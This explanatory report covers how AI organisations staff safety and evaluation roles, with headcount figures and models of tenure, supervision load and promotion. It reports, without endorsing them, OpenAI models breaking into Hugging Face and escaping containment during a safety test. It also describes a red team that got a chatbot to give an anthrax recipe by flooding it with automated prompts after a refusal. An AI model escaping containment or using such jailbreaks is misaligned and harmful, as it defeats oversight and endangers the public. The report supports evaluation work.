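# How fast-growing AI organisations staff safety and evaluation roles

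## Who does safety and evaluation work at AI organisations, and how fast is that workforce growing?

AI safety and evaluation staff study and test for the harm that advanced AI systems may do, and try to reduce it. They work for the companies that train these systems, for government institutes, and for outside organisations that test the companies' models or review their safety practices. The testing work is so new that few people can have done it for more than a few years. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found what became Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, March 2024). The British government opened a testing institute in November 2023.

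Demand for safety and evaluation staff rose sharply in 2026. In July, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described the break-in alongside testers' complaints that their time and access were shrinking. In late September, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Employers now have more posts to fill than there are people with experience of the work. Armies and civilian agencies that multiplied in size within a few years had the same difficulty, and they left much fuller records of how they coped.

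### Three kinds of role

A safety role is a job that mainly involves reducing the harm AI systems may do, through research, safeguards or policy. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests, for instance by making it decline them. For example, Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in March 2026.

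An evaluation role mainly involves testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist, has such a job at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where he leads the red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. A reporter watched the work for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in May 2026. Four experts asked a chatbot what they would need to make anthrax. It declined, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The red team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the company concerned, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

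Some evaluators measure what a model can do in biology or hacking, others check whether it lies or takes actions nobody assigned, and others examine a company's safety procedures. The methods are unsettled, so a new evaluator cannot simply learn an agreed procedure and apply it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations are getting less accurate as the systems become more complex.

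Someone in an oversight role has the authority to review, delay or block a decision about an AI system, or to report on it independently. An evaluator may discover that a model will explain how to make a pathogen, but someone else decides whether to release it. Zico Kolter, a professor, leads OpenAI's safety panel. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, ranked this post as possibly among the most important in the technology industry. Independent reporting is the weaker form of oversight. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a contractor wrote a report on how OpenAI's models had escaped containment. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the report, according to CNBC (2026).

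### How the employers differ

Developers, the companies that train frontier AI models, have most of the money and control access to their own models. The leading ones have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. Developers' own staff run evaluations, and management then decides whether to fix a problem, postpone a release or go ahead. A safety researcher at a developer can therefore work closely with a model but have no say over its release. Former employees told the Bloomberg columnist that they had rarely seen their companies hold a model back over safety concerns.

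Government institutes have public money and official standing, but limited power. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no regulatory power. Its website lists funding of £66 million per financial year and access to leading models before their release. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers get no information about how companies train their top models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if the companies discuss their methods only in general terms, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case.

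The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026. It has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026). But by November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

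Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test developers' models or review their safety practices. METR and Apollo Research are nonprofit or small specialist groups, and large accounting and consulting firms such as Accenture are also entering the field. Independent evaluators cannot stop a release, and a developer can limit their access or do without them. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (units of model use that would otherwise cost money). Other evaluators do take developers' money. Anthropic is paying directly for Accenture staff to work as embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff.

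External testers' access varies from one test to the next. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving testers early checkpoints (copies of a model saved before its release) and versions with fewer safeguards. Some organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave UK AISI an early snapshot of a model on 22 September 2025 to test for misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with its makers' intentions), and also gave Apollo Research a pre-deployment snapshot.

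Some testers get worse arrangements than these. They told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they share a single connection with other testers, which cuts them off at a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these limits to the system being voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side". Brundage (2026), a paper on auditing with co-authors from more than two dozen organisations, similarly concluded that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Extra staff at an independent evaluator will not remove this limit, but legislation might. California's governor signed two bills in September 2026, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors, but neither the state nor Congress had by then given private evaluators a general right of entry to developers.

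### How fast the organisations are growing

Growth figures exist for whole organisations and budgets, but rarely for safety teams. In March 2026, OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026), which cited a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources. The best source on the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* covered the institute's extra funding in October, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, in July. The newest team is at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose plans appeared in Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global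 Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026).

| Organisation | Measure | Figures, with dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All staff | About 4,500 (March 2026); about 8,000 planned for the end of 2026 | Bloomberg, from unnamed sources of the Financial Times |
| UK AISI | Technical staff | Over 100 (June 2026) | AI Security Institute, official advertisement |
| UK AISI | All staff | Approximately 200 (June 2026) | AI Security Institute, official advertisement |
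| UK AISI | Government funding | £66 million a year (June 2026) | AI Security Institute, official website |
| UK AISI | New government funding | A further £120 million (announced 24 October 2026) | AFP, from a government statement |
| CAISI | Annual budget | $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 | FedScoop |
| METR | Income | $13.6 million in contributions (2024); about $71 million in commitments (six months to August 2026) | CNBC, from a tax filing and METR's announcement |
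| METR | Employees | 20 (March 2024); fewer than 50 full-time (October 2026) | TIME; CNBC, from METR's website |
| Vals AI | Employees | 8 (start of 2026); roughly 30 (October 2026) | CNBC, from the chief executive |
| ByteDance | Researchers sought for a new safety team | 10 (October 2026) | Tech Times UK, from a recruitment notice |

OpenAI's plan would increase its workforce by 78 per cent in about nine months. It is a poor guide to the growth of safety work, because the new employees were mainly to work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Some of the researchers may take safety roles, but the report gave no number for them.

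The UK institute has about 200 staff, according to its own advertisement for someone to lead them. A month earlier, in May 2026, The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees". The staff is unlikely to have doubled in a month, and both the advertisement and the institute's website put the technical staff at over 100, so the newspaper most likely reported the technical headcount as the total. The other hundred or so work in policy, operations, delivery and national security.

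Published figures for the institute's funding are also inconsistent. The New York Times reported £360 million in government backing, and a September 2026 column in Mint reported that the institute received £240 million in 2025. If the institute runs on £66 million a year, neither figure can be a yearly budget, and both presumably cover several years. The £120 million of October 2026 equals almost two years of funding at the present rate. How many people it will pay for depends on how much of it goes to computing and research grants, which the institute also funds.

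CAISI's budget has not grown in cash terms. It remains $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart spends. A House bill would double it to $20 million, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at a hearing that the centre could use more money and said it was hard to recruit testers when private companies pay them far more.

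METR's income has grown less than it appears, because donors gave the $13.6 million in one year but may pay the $71 million in commitments over a longer period. Still, its funding has grown faster than its staff. METR had 20 employees in early 2024 and has at most two and a half times as many now. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, has nearly quadrupled its staff in less than a year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. However, it builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for particular industries, and only part of that work overlaps with testing for danger.

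ByteDance's ten posts are vacancies, and the company has yet to show that it can fill them. It placed the new Alignment & Preparedness team within Seed, its AI research unit, and advertised the jobs in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. The Paper, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called the team the first standalone safety and alignment department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Seed has promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its most advanced models.

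### How people count safety staff, and why the counts disagree

No developer publishes the number of people in its safety teams, so outsiders have to estimate it. The most direct estimate came from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which produced it for the Bloomberg column of March 2026 after the developers declined to supply figures. Glass.ai identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 per cent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

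Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, to include aligning models with human values, keeping systems secure and trying to prevent chatbots from sending users into psychosis. The firm also looked among employees with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and are often not employees. These choices raise the count, but the search misses researchers whose public profiles are vague, incomplete or missing, which lowers it.

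OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic made the most specific objection, saying that safety work runs through all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" how many of its employees spend their working days on making advanced AI less risky. OpenAI said its teams were large and growing, Google DeepMind called its own extensive, and xAI did not answer. The objection about method is fair, because an engineer on a product team may spend most of her week on safeguards without any public record of it. But the companies could have published their own figures, and none did. Even if Glass.ai missed half the relevant people, safety staff would still make up less than 7 per cent of the workforce.

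An outside count of the whole field from September 2025, which used quite different rules, came to 620 people in technical work at 68 active organisations and 489 in non-technical work at 45. Its compiler listed organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) or contribute significantly to it, with a separate list for governance, policy and advocacy. The compiler found organisations with an AI research tool and estimated their staff numbers from their websites in full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one. The compiler's estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 gave growth of 21 per cent a year.

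One reader, an academic, pointed out that that count covers people at AI safety organisations, not everyone doing safety work, and that many university researchers do such work without the label. Another reader, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the governance of very advanced AI. The compiler conceded that some of the fractions were guesses and might be too high. The count largely omitted Chinese institutes. It also mistakenly lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another.

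Estimates of Anthropic's safety staff vary widely by method. The field count listed 40 technical safety staff in September 2025, Glass.ai found 119 six months later, and Anthropic considers 119 much too low. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but definitions probably explain more, because the field count covered research on the safety of advanced AI, while Glass.ai also included security work and protection of users' mental health. UK AISI is a better test of outside estimates because it publishes its own numbers. The field count listed 75 people there, 50 technical and 25 in governance, while the institute reported roughly 200 nine months later. The outside figure was probably low here too, even though the institute has a public website and an official headcount, so outside estimates for developers deserve at least as much doubt. They can support the claim that safety staff at the big developers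 number in the hundreds and form a small share of the total, but not a growth rate for any one team.

### Tenure, promotion and attrition

No developer, government institute or independent evaluator publishes how long its safety staff have worked there, how long they wait for promotion, or what share of them leave each year. The public record consists of individual departures, usually of senior people. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike; within a year both men had left and the company had dissolved the team. CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next director resigned after a few months. These cases show that turnover among senior staff can be very fast, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many colleagues stayed.

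The closest thing to an official statement on tenure is UK AISI's advertisement for a director, which lists a minimum assignment of three years as an expectation rather than a contractual term.

A change in headcount shows only the difference between hires and departures, so it can't be used to work out either number. An evaluation organisation that grew from 20 employees to 45 might have hired 25 people and lost none, or hired 40 and lost 15. In the second case, as few as five of the original 20 might remain to teach the newcomers.

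## What does fast growth do to experience, supervision and promotion?

Headcount and attrition together are nearly enough to work out how many long-serving staff an organisation still has. Let G be this year's headcount divided by last year's, so that G = 2 means the organisation doubled. Let L be the share of last year's staff who left during the year. An organisation that had 100 people a year ago now has 100 × G. Of the original 100, 100 × (1 − L) are still there, and everyone else arrived within the past year. The share of staff with more than one year's tenure is therefore:

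(1 − L) / G

Now suppose that growth and attrition were the same in earlier years, and that long-serving staff are as likely to leave as recent arrivals. Each further year multiplies the share by the same fraction, so the share of staff with more than t years' tenure is:

((1 − L) / G)^t

Median tenure is the value of t at which this share equals one-half.

If an organisation loses 15 per cent of its staff a year and doubles its headcount every year, only 42.5 per cent of its people have been there for more than a year and 18 per cent for more than two, and median tenure is about ten months. If it loses staff at the same rate but grows by 10 per cent a year, 77 per cent have been there for more than a year and 60 per cent for more than two, and median tenure is 2.7 years.

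Attrition has little effect on median tenure in the organisation that doubles every year. If annual attrition rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the median would fall only from about 0.9 years to 0.7. In the organisation growing at 10 per cent a year, the same rise would cut the median from 3.5 years to 1.5.

### How close the two cases are to real AI companies

Fifteen per cent is a guess, but it is roughly in line with outside estimates. Fortune (2025) reported estimates from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, that put two-year retention at 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. The figures cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If those people left at a steady rate, the companies lost about 11, 12 and 18 per cent of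 them a year. These estimates are for employees in general, and attrition among safety staff could be quite different.

The growth rates are realistic too. A company that starts with 100 people, doubles in size and loses 15 must hire 115, or 7.7 for every person who leaves. If it grows by 10 per cent and loses the same number, it must hire 25, or 1.7 for every leaver. Fortune (2026) published actual ratios for researchers and advanced engineers, using figures from the talent-data company Zeki. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each leaver in the spring of 2023 but only about two by the third quarter of 2026, which is close to the ratio in the slow-growth example. OpenAI's ratio was 5.7 to 1, nearer to the fast-growth example, and Anthropic's was 22 to 1.

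*Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay by a former employee, provides a direct check on tenure. The writer, an engineer, joined in May 2024, when the company had a little over 1,000 people. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he was in the top 30 per cent by tenure. With G = 3 and L = 15 per cent, the formula gives 28 per cent. The match is good, but the test is weak, because over a single year the formula simply divides the number of staff who stayed by the new headcount. Any attrition between zero and 30 per cent would have given an answer between 33 and 23 per cent.

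The same calculation limits the share of staff who can have been there before the growth, even where attrition is unknown, because L cannot be less than zero. Even if nobody left Vals AI as it grew from 8 employees to roughly 30, only about 27 per cent of its staff in October 2026 could have been there since January. If OpenAI grows from 4,500 people to 8,000 as planned, at most 56 per cent of its staff in December 2026 will have been there in March.

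### The load on supervisors

People in their first year need help from people who have been there longer. This is true even of experienced hires, who know the work but not the organisation's tools, records and colleagues. The number of first-year staff for each person with more than a year's tenure is the first group's share divided by the second's, which simplifies to:

G / (1 − L) − 1

The organisation that doubles every year has 1.35 first-year staff for each person with more than a year's tenure. The one that grows by 10 per cent has 0.29, or about two for every seven people who can help the newcomers.

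As an illustration, if each first-year employee takes up one day a week of a longer-serving colleague's time, the slow-growing organisation spends 6 per cent of its longer-serving staff's time helping new people, and the fast-growing one spends 27 per cent. If each new employee needs two days a week, the figures are 12 and 54 per cent. Most supervisors in the fast-growing organisation are also fairly new, since 57.5 per cent of staff with more than one year's tenure have less than two.

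Fellowships that train people for safety work run short of mentors for much the same reason. Expanding armies responded to a similar shortage by building new units around cadres, small groups of experienced soldiers taken from existing units. Neither fellowships nor cadres create experienced people. Moving a cadre spreads experience more evenly, but the original unit has to manage without those soldiers.

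### How long people wait for promotion

Fast growth also creates senior posts, and somebody has to fill them. Suppose that one post in eight is a lead post, and that the organisation fills every one with its longest-serving staff. The leads are then the eighth of the workforce with the longest tenure. The wait for promotion is the value of t at which the share of staff with more than t years' tenure has fallen to one-eighth:

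t = ln 8 / ln(G / (1 − L))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The wait is about 2.4 years if the organisation doubles every year and 8.1 years if it grows by 10 per cent a year.

Recruiting leads from outside lengthens the wait for promotion. If half the leads come from outside, every sixteen posts include one lead from outside, one promoted from within and fourteen people who are not leads. One in fifteen of those who started below lead level therefore holds a lead post, so ln 15 replaces ln 8 in the formula. If leads from outside leave at the same rate as everyone else, the wait rises to about 3.2 years in the first organisation and 10.5 in the second. An organisation that doubles every year still promotes its own people very quickly, even if it recruits half its leads elsewhere.

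| Measure, with 15 per cent attrition | Headcount doubles each year | Headcount grows 10 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with more than one year's tenure | 42.5% | 77% |
| Staff with more than two years' tenure | 18% | 60% |
| Median tenure | 0.8 years | 2.7 years |
| First-year staff per longer-serving colleague | 1.35 | 0.29 |
| Wait for a lead post, all leads from within | 2.4 years | 8.1 years |
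| Wait for a lead post, half the leads from outside | 3.2 years | 10.5 years |

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz worked out the general form of this result in 1973. He wanted to know what would happen to people's careers when national populations stopped growing. Keyfitz and Caswell (2005), in *Applied Mathematical Demography*, give a condensed version. Let k be the number of people above a given rank divided by the number below it. People enter work at age α and retire at age β, the population grows at rate r, and workers die at a constant rate µ. If promotion goes by seniority, a person passes the rank at age x:

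x = −(1 / (r + µ)) × ln[(k·e^(−(r+µ)α) + e^(−(r+µ)β)) / (k + 1)]

AI organisations are too young for retirement to matter much, so β can go to infinity, and µ can be the rate at which people leave instead of the death rate. The wait, x − α, then becomes ln((k + 1)/k) / (r + µ). One lead for every seven other people means k = 1/7, which gives ln 8 / (r + µ). This is the formula used above, with r = ln G and µ = −ln(1 − L).

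Keyfitz's numbers were for whole working lives and much slower growth. At 1968 American male death rates, a man would reach the midpoint of a hierarchy at about age 41 in a population of constant size, and at about 33 in one growing by 4 per cent a year. For a rank two-thirds of the way up, a fall in growth from 2 per cent to zero would delay promotion by about four and a half years.

Growth and deaths enter the formula in the same way, but Keyfitz found that growth had the larger effect in practice because it varied about three times as much between populations. In an organisation that doubles every year and loses 15 per cent of its staff, growth accounts for about four-fifths of the speed of promotion. With the same losses but 10 per cent annual growth, it accounts for little more than a third, and most new leads replace a colleague who has left.

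Keyfitz's model counted everyone of working age as a competitor for promotion. Cantrell and Clark (1982), in *Individual mobility, population growth and labor force participation*, counted only people in the labour force, and found that the earlier retirement of older men offset some of the effect of slower population growth on promotion. Similarly, an AI organisation that loses mainly senior people will promote junior staff sooner than the formula predicts, but it will also lose more of its experience.

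Keyfitz also compared promotion to a chain letter, in which each recipient pays the person at the top of a list, adds his own name at the bottom and sends the letter on. He gets his money only if new people keep joining, and promotion in a fast-growing organisation depends on new recruits in the same way. If the organisation that doubles every year stops growing, lead posts become vacant only when leads depart. Someone who joined on the day growth stopped would wait 12.8 years for promotion, compared with 2.4 years for those who became leads during the expansion.

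Few AI organisations promote strictly by seniority. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes a company that has historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. An able person there might lead a team after a year, while a longer-serving colleague waits longer or never becomes a lead. The formula is therefore best read as a measure of how quickly lead posts become available, rather than a prediction of anyone's career. It still implies that an organisation that doubles every year and promotes from within must give many lead posts to people with less than three years' tenure.

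### Penrose's limit on growth

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that the supply of experienced managers limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can eventually become. Managers learn how their firm operates by working together there, and the firm cannot buy that knowledge from outside. The existing managers therefore have to plan an expansion and also bring in and teach the new managers it needs. If the firm keeps growing at the same pace, they have too little time for either task, and current operations suffer. Once the new managers have learned how the firm works, they and the managers who taught them can take on the next expansion.

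Economists call the resulting prediction the Penrose effect. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, a study of Japanese firms in American industries, describes the effect this way: a firm cannot stay effective if it grows fast in successive periods, so a firm with foresight will slow down after a burst of growth.

The second part is easier to test, because growth is easier to measure than effectiveness. Lockett, Wiklund, Davidsson and Girma (2011) studied 11,525 Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996, separating growth through hiring from growth through acquisitions. They found that firms that had grown through hiring later grew more slowly. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019 and found the same. The Dutch firms were on average smaller and younger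 than the Swedish ones, so they are somewhat better comparisons for AI evaluators, although the sample excluded surviving firms that had fewer than 20 employees at the end.

The two studies had different findings on acquisitions. The Swedish firms grew faster through their own hiring after buying another firm, presumably because they also gained its managers and opportunities. The Dutch firms grew more slowly at first, though the slowdown was smaller than after a burst of their own hiring. Their growth sped up two to four years after an acquisition, most clearly when the two firms' businesses were related but not identical. An AI organisation that takes on a whole team from elsewhere might likewise need a few years before the team reduces the load on its existing managers.

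These results support Penrose's prediction better than they support her explanation. Neither study observed how managers spent their time. A firm may also slow down because it has already taken its easiest opportunities, which Lockett's team gave as part of their explanation. An AI safety team is in a different position because it has plenty to test. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues also cite recent work for the view that the strength of the effect depends on how managers divide their attention and how well a firm redeploys its resources.

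OpenAI's growth is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on how fast a firm can grow. The company roughly tripled in the year to mid-2025, grew by about another 50 per cent by March 2026, and planned to keep expanding quickly. But Penrose also allowed that a firm might keep growing and run less well, and *Reflections on OpenAI* describes something like this. Its author wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including communication, reporting structures and hiring. He also wrote that nearly everyone in the leadership was doing a drastically different job from two or three years earlier, and guessed that this alone explained about 70 per cent of leaders' departures. If he is right, fast growth raises attrition among the people new staff most need. However, he is a single witness from the product side of the company, and he admired much of what he saw there.

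### Brooks's law

Penrose wrote about whole firms over several years, while Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist, wrote about single projects with deadlines. He argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New people need time to learn the project before they contribute, and the people who teach them stop their own work to do so. Coordination also becomes harder, because a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to consult each other. A team of 10 has 45 such pairs, and a team of 20 has 190.

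A new person helps a team meet a deadline only if she produces more by then than her colleagues would have produced in the time they spend on her. This is unlikely when an evaluation team is a week from a release date. Outside testers who now get days with a model instead of weeks can hardly train anyone in that time, so they have to rely on their existing staff.

The evidence on Brooks's law concerns both whether people in larger teams each produce less and whether adding people makes a project finish later. Individual output can fall without delaying the project, because twenty people who each produce a little less than before still produce more in total than ten.

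Studies of open-source software, where anyone may contribute and the records are public, long disagreed about how team size affects output per person. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argued that a project's output can rise faster than its number of contributors. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues tried to explain why researchers with similar data and methods had reached opposite answers. They started from a database of more than 125 million repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Only 1.4 per cent were original projects with several contributors and a substantial history. They then chose 201 active projects covering every team size from two people to more than a thousand, because a random sample would have been almost all tiny teams.

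Gote and colleagues measured productivity in eight ways, from the number of changes each person made to the complexity of the code, and found that individual productivity fell as teams grew. Changes in how contributors worked together could account for the decline. They also showed that careless selection and measurement could make productivity falsely appear to rise with team size. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which used the study for a replication, notes that the original study found a negative relationship whether the researchers fitted straight lines or curves.

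Other work is less discouraging about small teams. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes research in which open-source output rose faster than team size, but the advantage began to shrink once a team had more than ten members. Many evaluation teams are probably small enough for this to matter. However, none of these studies closely matches their situation, because open-source contributors are often volunteers, and many make a single change and never return.

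The evidence against Brooks is stronger on delay. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, called the popular version of the law wrong. He drew on research going back to Barry Boehm, which found that extra staff can shorten a project, but only down to a minimum length. *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*, from the software-estimation company QSM, compared projects in the company's database. Large teams did not take notably longer than average. Extra staff gave small projects some benefit, which disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. The larger penalties were in quality and cost.

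*Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) reports that Brooks largely stood by his law twenty years after his book appeared, still calling it "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth". Managers have been less persuaded. McConnell cites a British study in which about half of the managers whose projects had run more than 30 per cent over schedule or budget tried to rescue them by adding staff.

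Adding engineers to a project worked for Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A mostly senior team of about 17 people built it in seven weeks, according to *Reflections on OpenAI*. When the team needed help to meet its launch date, it asked for experienced engineers from ChatGPT, and two joined the next day. They already worked at the company and had relevant experience, so the team could avoid much of the teaching that causes Brooks's delay. An AI organisation can expand an urgent evaluation in the same way if it has suitable people on other teams, but this is harder when most of its staff arrived within the past year.

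QSM's finding about quality may matter more for evaluation work than any delay. People waiting for a test will notice if it is late, but a hurried test that misses a dangerous ability looks the same as a thorough one that found nothing.

### Limits of the model

Tenure can be a misleading measure of competence. Someone with five years' experience testing models who changed organisations last month counts as a first-year employee, while a four-year employee who moved from a product team to an evaluation role last week counts as a supervisor. Hiring experienced people from outside can therefore make an organisation more capable while lowering its median tenure. Long tenure may also be worth less in a field where the models and the methods for testing them change every year.

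Growth also comes in bursts, when money arrives or a government announces a new institute. Suppose three organisations each quadruple in two years and lose 15 per cent of their staff a year. At the end, 18 per cent of the staff in each have more than two years' tenure. But the number of first-year staff for each longer-serving colleague is 1.35 in the organisation that doubled each year, 3.7 in the one that did all its growing in the second year, and 0.18 in the one that did all its growing in the first. Neither the average annual growth rate nor the total growth over the two years would show this difference. Chance also matters in a team of ten, where two departures might remove everyone who knows how a particular test works.

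AI tools may change how many people one supervisor can support. A ratio of one lead to seven other people is close to that in SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, which found that engineers per manager rose from 5.87 to 7.65 over nine years. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives higher figures, about 12 at twelve large technology companies and 15 at start-ups, and links the increase to AI tools. The reports are hard to reconcile because the newer one puts the large companies' ratio at about 10 even before the latest rise. They probably cover different companies, and neither looks at safety teams separately.

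If an organisation that doubles every year moved from seven people per lead to twelve, the wait for promotion would lengthen from 2.4 years to 3.0, and each lead would have 7.5 first-year staff instead of 4.6. Whether a lead could cope depends on which part of the job AI tools make easier. SignalFire reports that the bottleneck in software has moved from writing code to reviewing it, and that junior engineers can slow a team down as a result. If evaluation work follows the same pattern, the tools would let first-year staff produce more tests while adding to the work of the few people able to check them.

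## How much can hiring experienced people achieve?

An organisation that is short of supervisors can try to recruit experienced people, and three kinds of experience may help. People with AI safety experience have tested models, built safeguards or studied how models go wrong. People from a related field, such as cyber security, biosecurity, audit or intelligence, know the threats or the inspection methods but may know little about AI models. People with management experience have hired and supervised staff in a fast-growing organisation. People with AI safety experience are rare, while security engineers, auditors and managers work throughout the economy.

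Some posts call for all three kinds of experience. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, reported that the duties included ensuring that the company develops and deploys AI systems safely. The harms ranged from cyber attacks to damage to users' mental health, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. The person hired would need to understand AI models, work with specialists in other subjects and run a team. UK AISI has recruited from both developers and intelligence agencies, and spreads these kinds of experience across different people.

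Employers often insist on some knowledge of AI safety, even for management posts. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice and runs a job board, describes experienced professionals who are rejected early for jobs that match their background. This is often because their written answers or interviews did not show enough understanding of the field or the employer's priorities. Employers usually require less of this knowledge for well-defined jobs, such as setting up a personnel or computer system.

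### What happens when experienced people change employers

Nobody has published a study of how AI safety staff perform after they change jobs. The best evidence comes from investment banks, which keep detailed records of performance and often hire from one another.

Bidwell (2011), in *Paying More to Get Less*, used personnel records from 2003 to 2009 for 5,260 workers in the American investment banking arm of a financial company. He compared people who had entered similar jobs by different routes, allowing for their rank, their type of work and the amount of hiring and turnover around them. He measured performance by managers' ratings of competence and contribution, and by a ranking against colleagues.

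The outside hires had more experience and education than the people the bank had promoted, and the bank initially paid them about 18 per cent more. Yet managers rated them lower for the first two years, after which the two groups were rated about the same. Bidwell checked whether this was because the weaker hires had left, and found that individuals improved as they stayed. This was most likely because they were learning how the bank worked. At any given time, an outside hire was 61 per cent more likely to be dismissed than someone promoted into a similar job, and 21 per cent more likely to resign. The outside hires who stayed were promoted sooner than those who had been promoted from within.

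Outside hires had a lower average mainly because they were much more likely than insiders to get below-median ratings. They were only slightly less likely to get the top rating. Hires referred by an employee ranked higher than other hires, but the other two performance measures showed no clear difference. Hires from agencies and search firms did worse than both referrals and unsolicited applicants. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety organisations finding senior candidates through trusted referrals and meetings at conferences, and these results give that practice modest support.

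Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, studied 1,052 stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. All were "stars", meaning that professional investors had voted them among the best in their industry in a magazine's annual poll. When stars changed firms, their performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered five years later. About 36 per cent left the new employer within three years, and another 29 per cent in the two years after that. The size of the fall depended on where they went:

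| Type of move | Share of analysts | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Between firms with similar resources | 57% | Fell for two years, then matched analysts who had stayed put |
| From one of the six largest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Fell most |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six largest | 18% | Often did not fall, but did not improve either |

Analysts who brought colleagues with them also did better than those who moved alone. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found no significant decline in performance among stars who moved with colleagues or to better-equipped firms. But hiring a whole team doesn't guarantee success. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, 70 of its professionals moved together to County NatWest Securities, and most of the stars among them left within two years.

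Groysberg and colleagues concluded that much of a star's performance depends on the employer. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that his old assistant could have obtained in under an hour. Selection may also explain part of the result, because an analyst who leaves a large bank for a small one may already be in decline.

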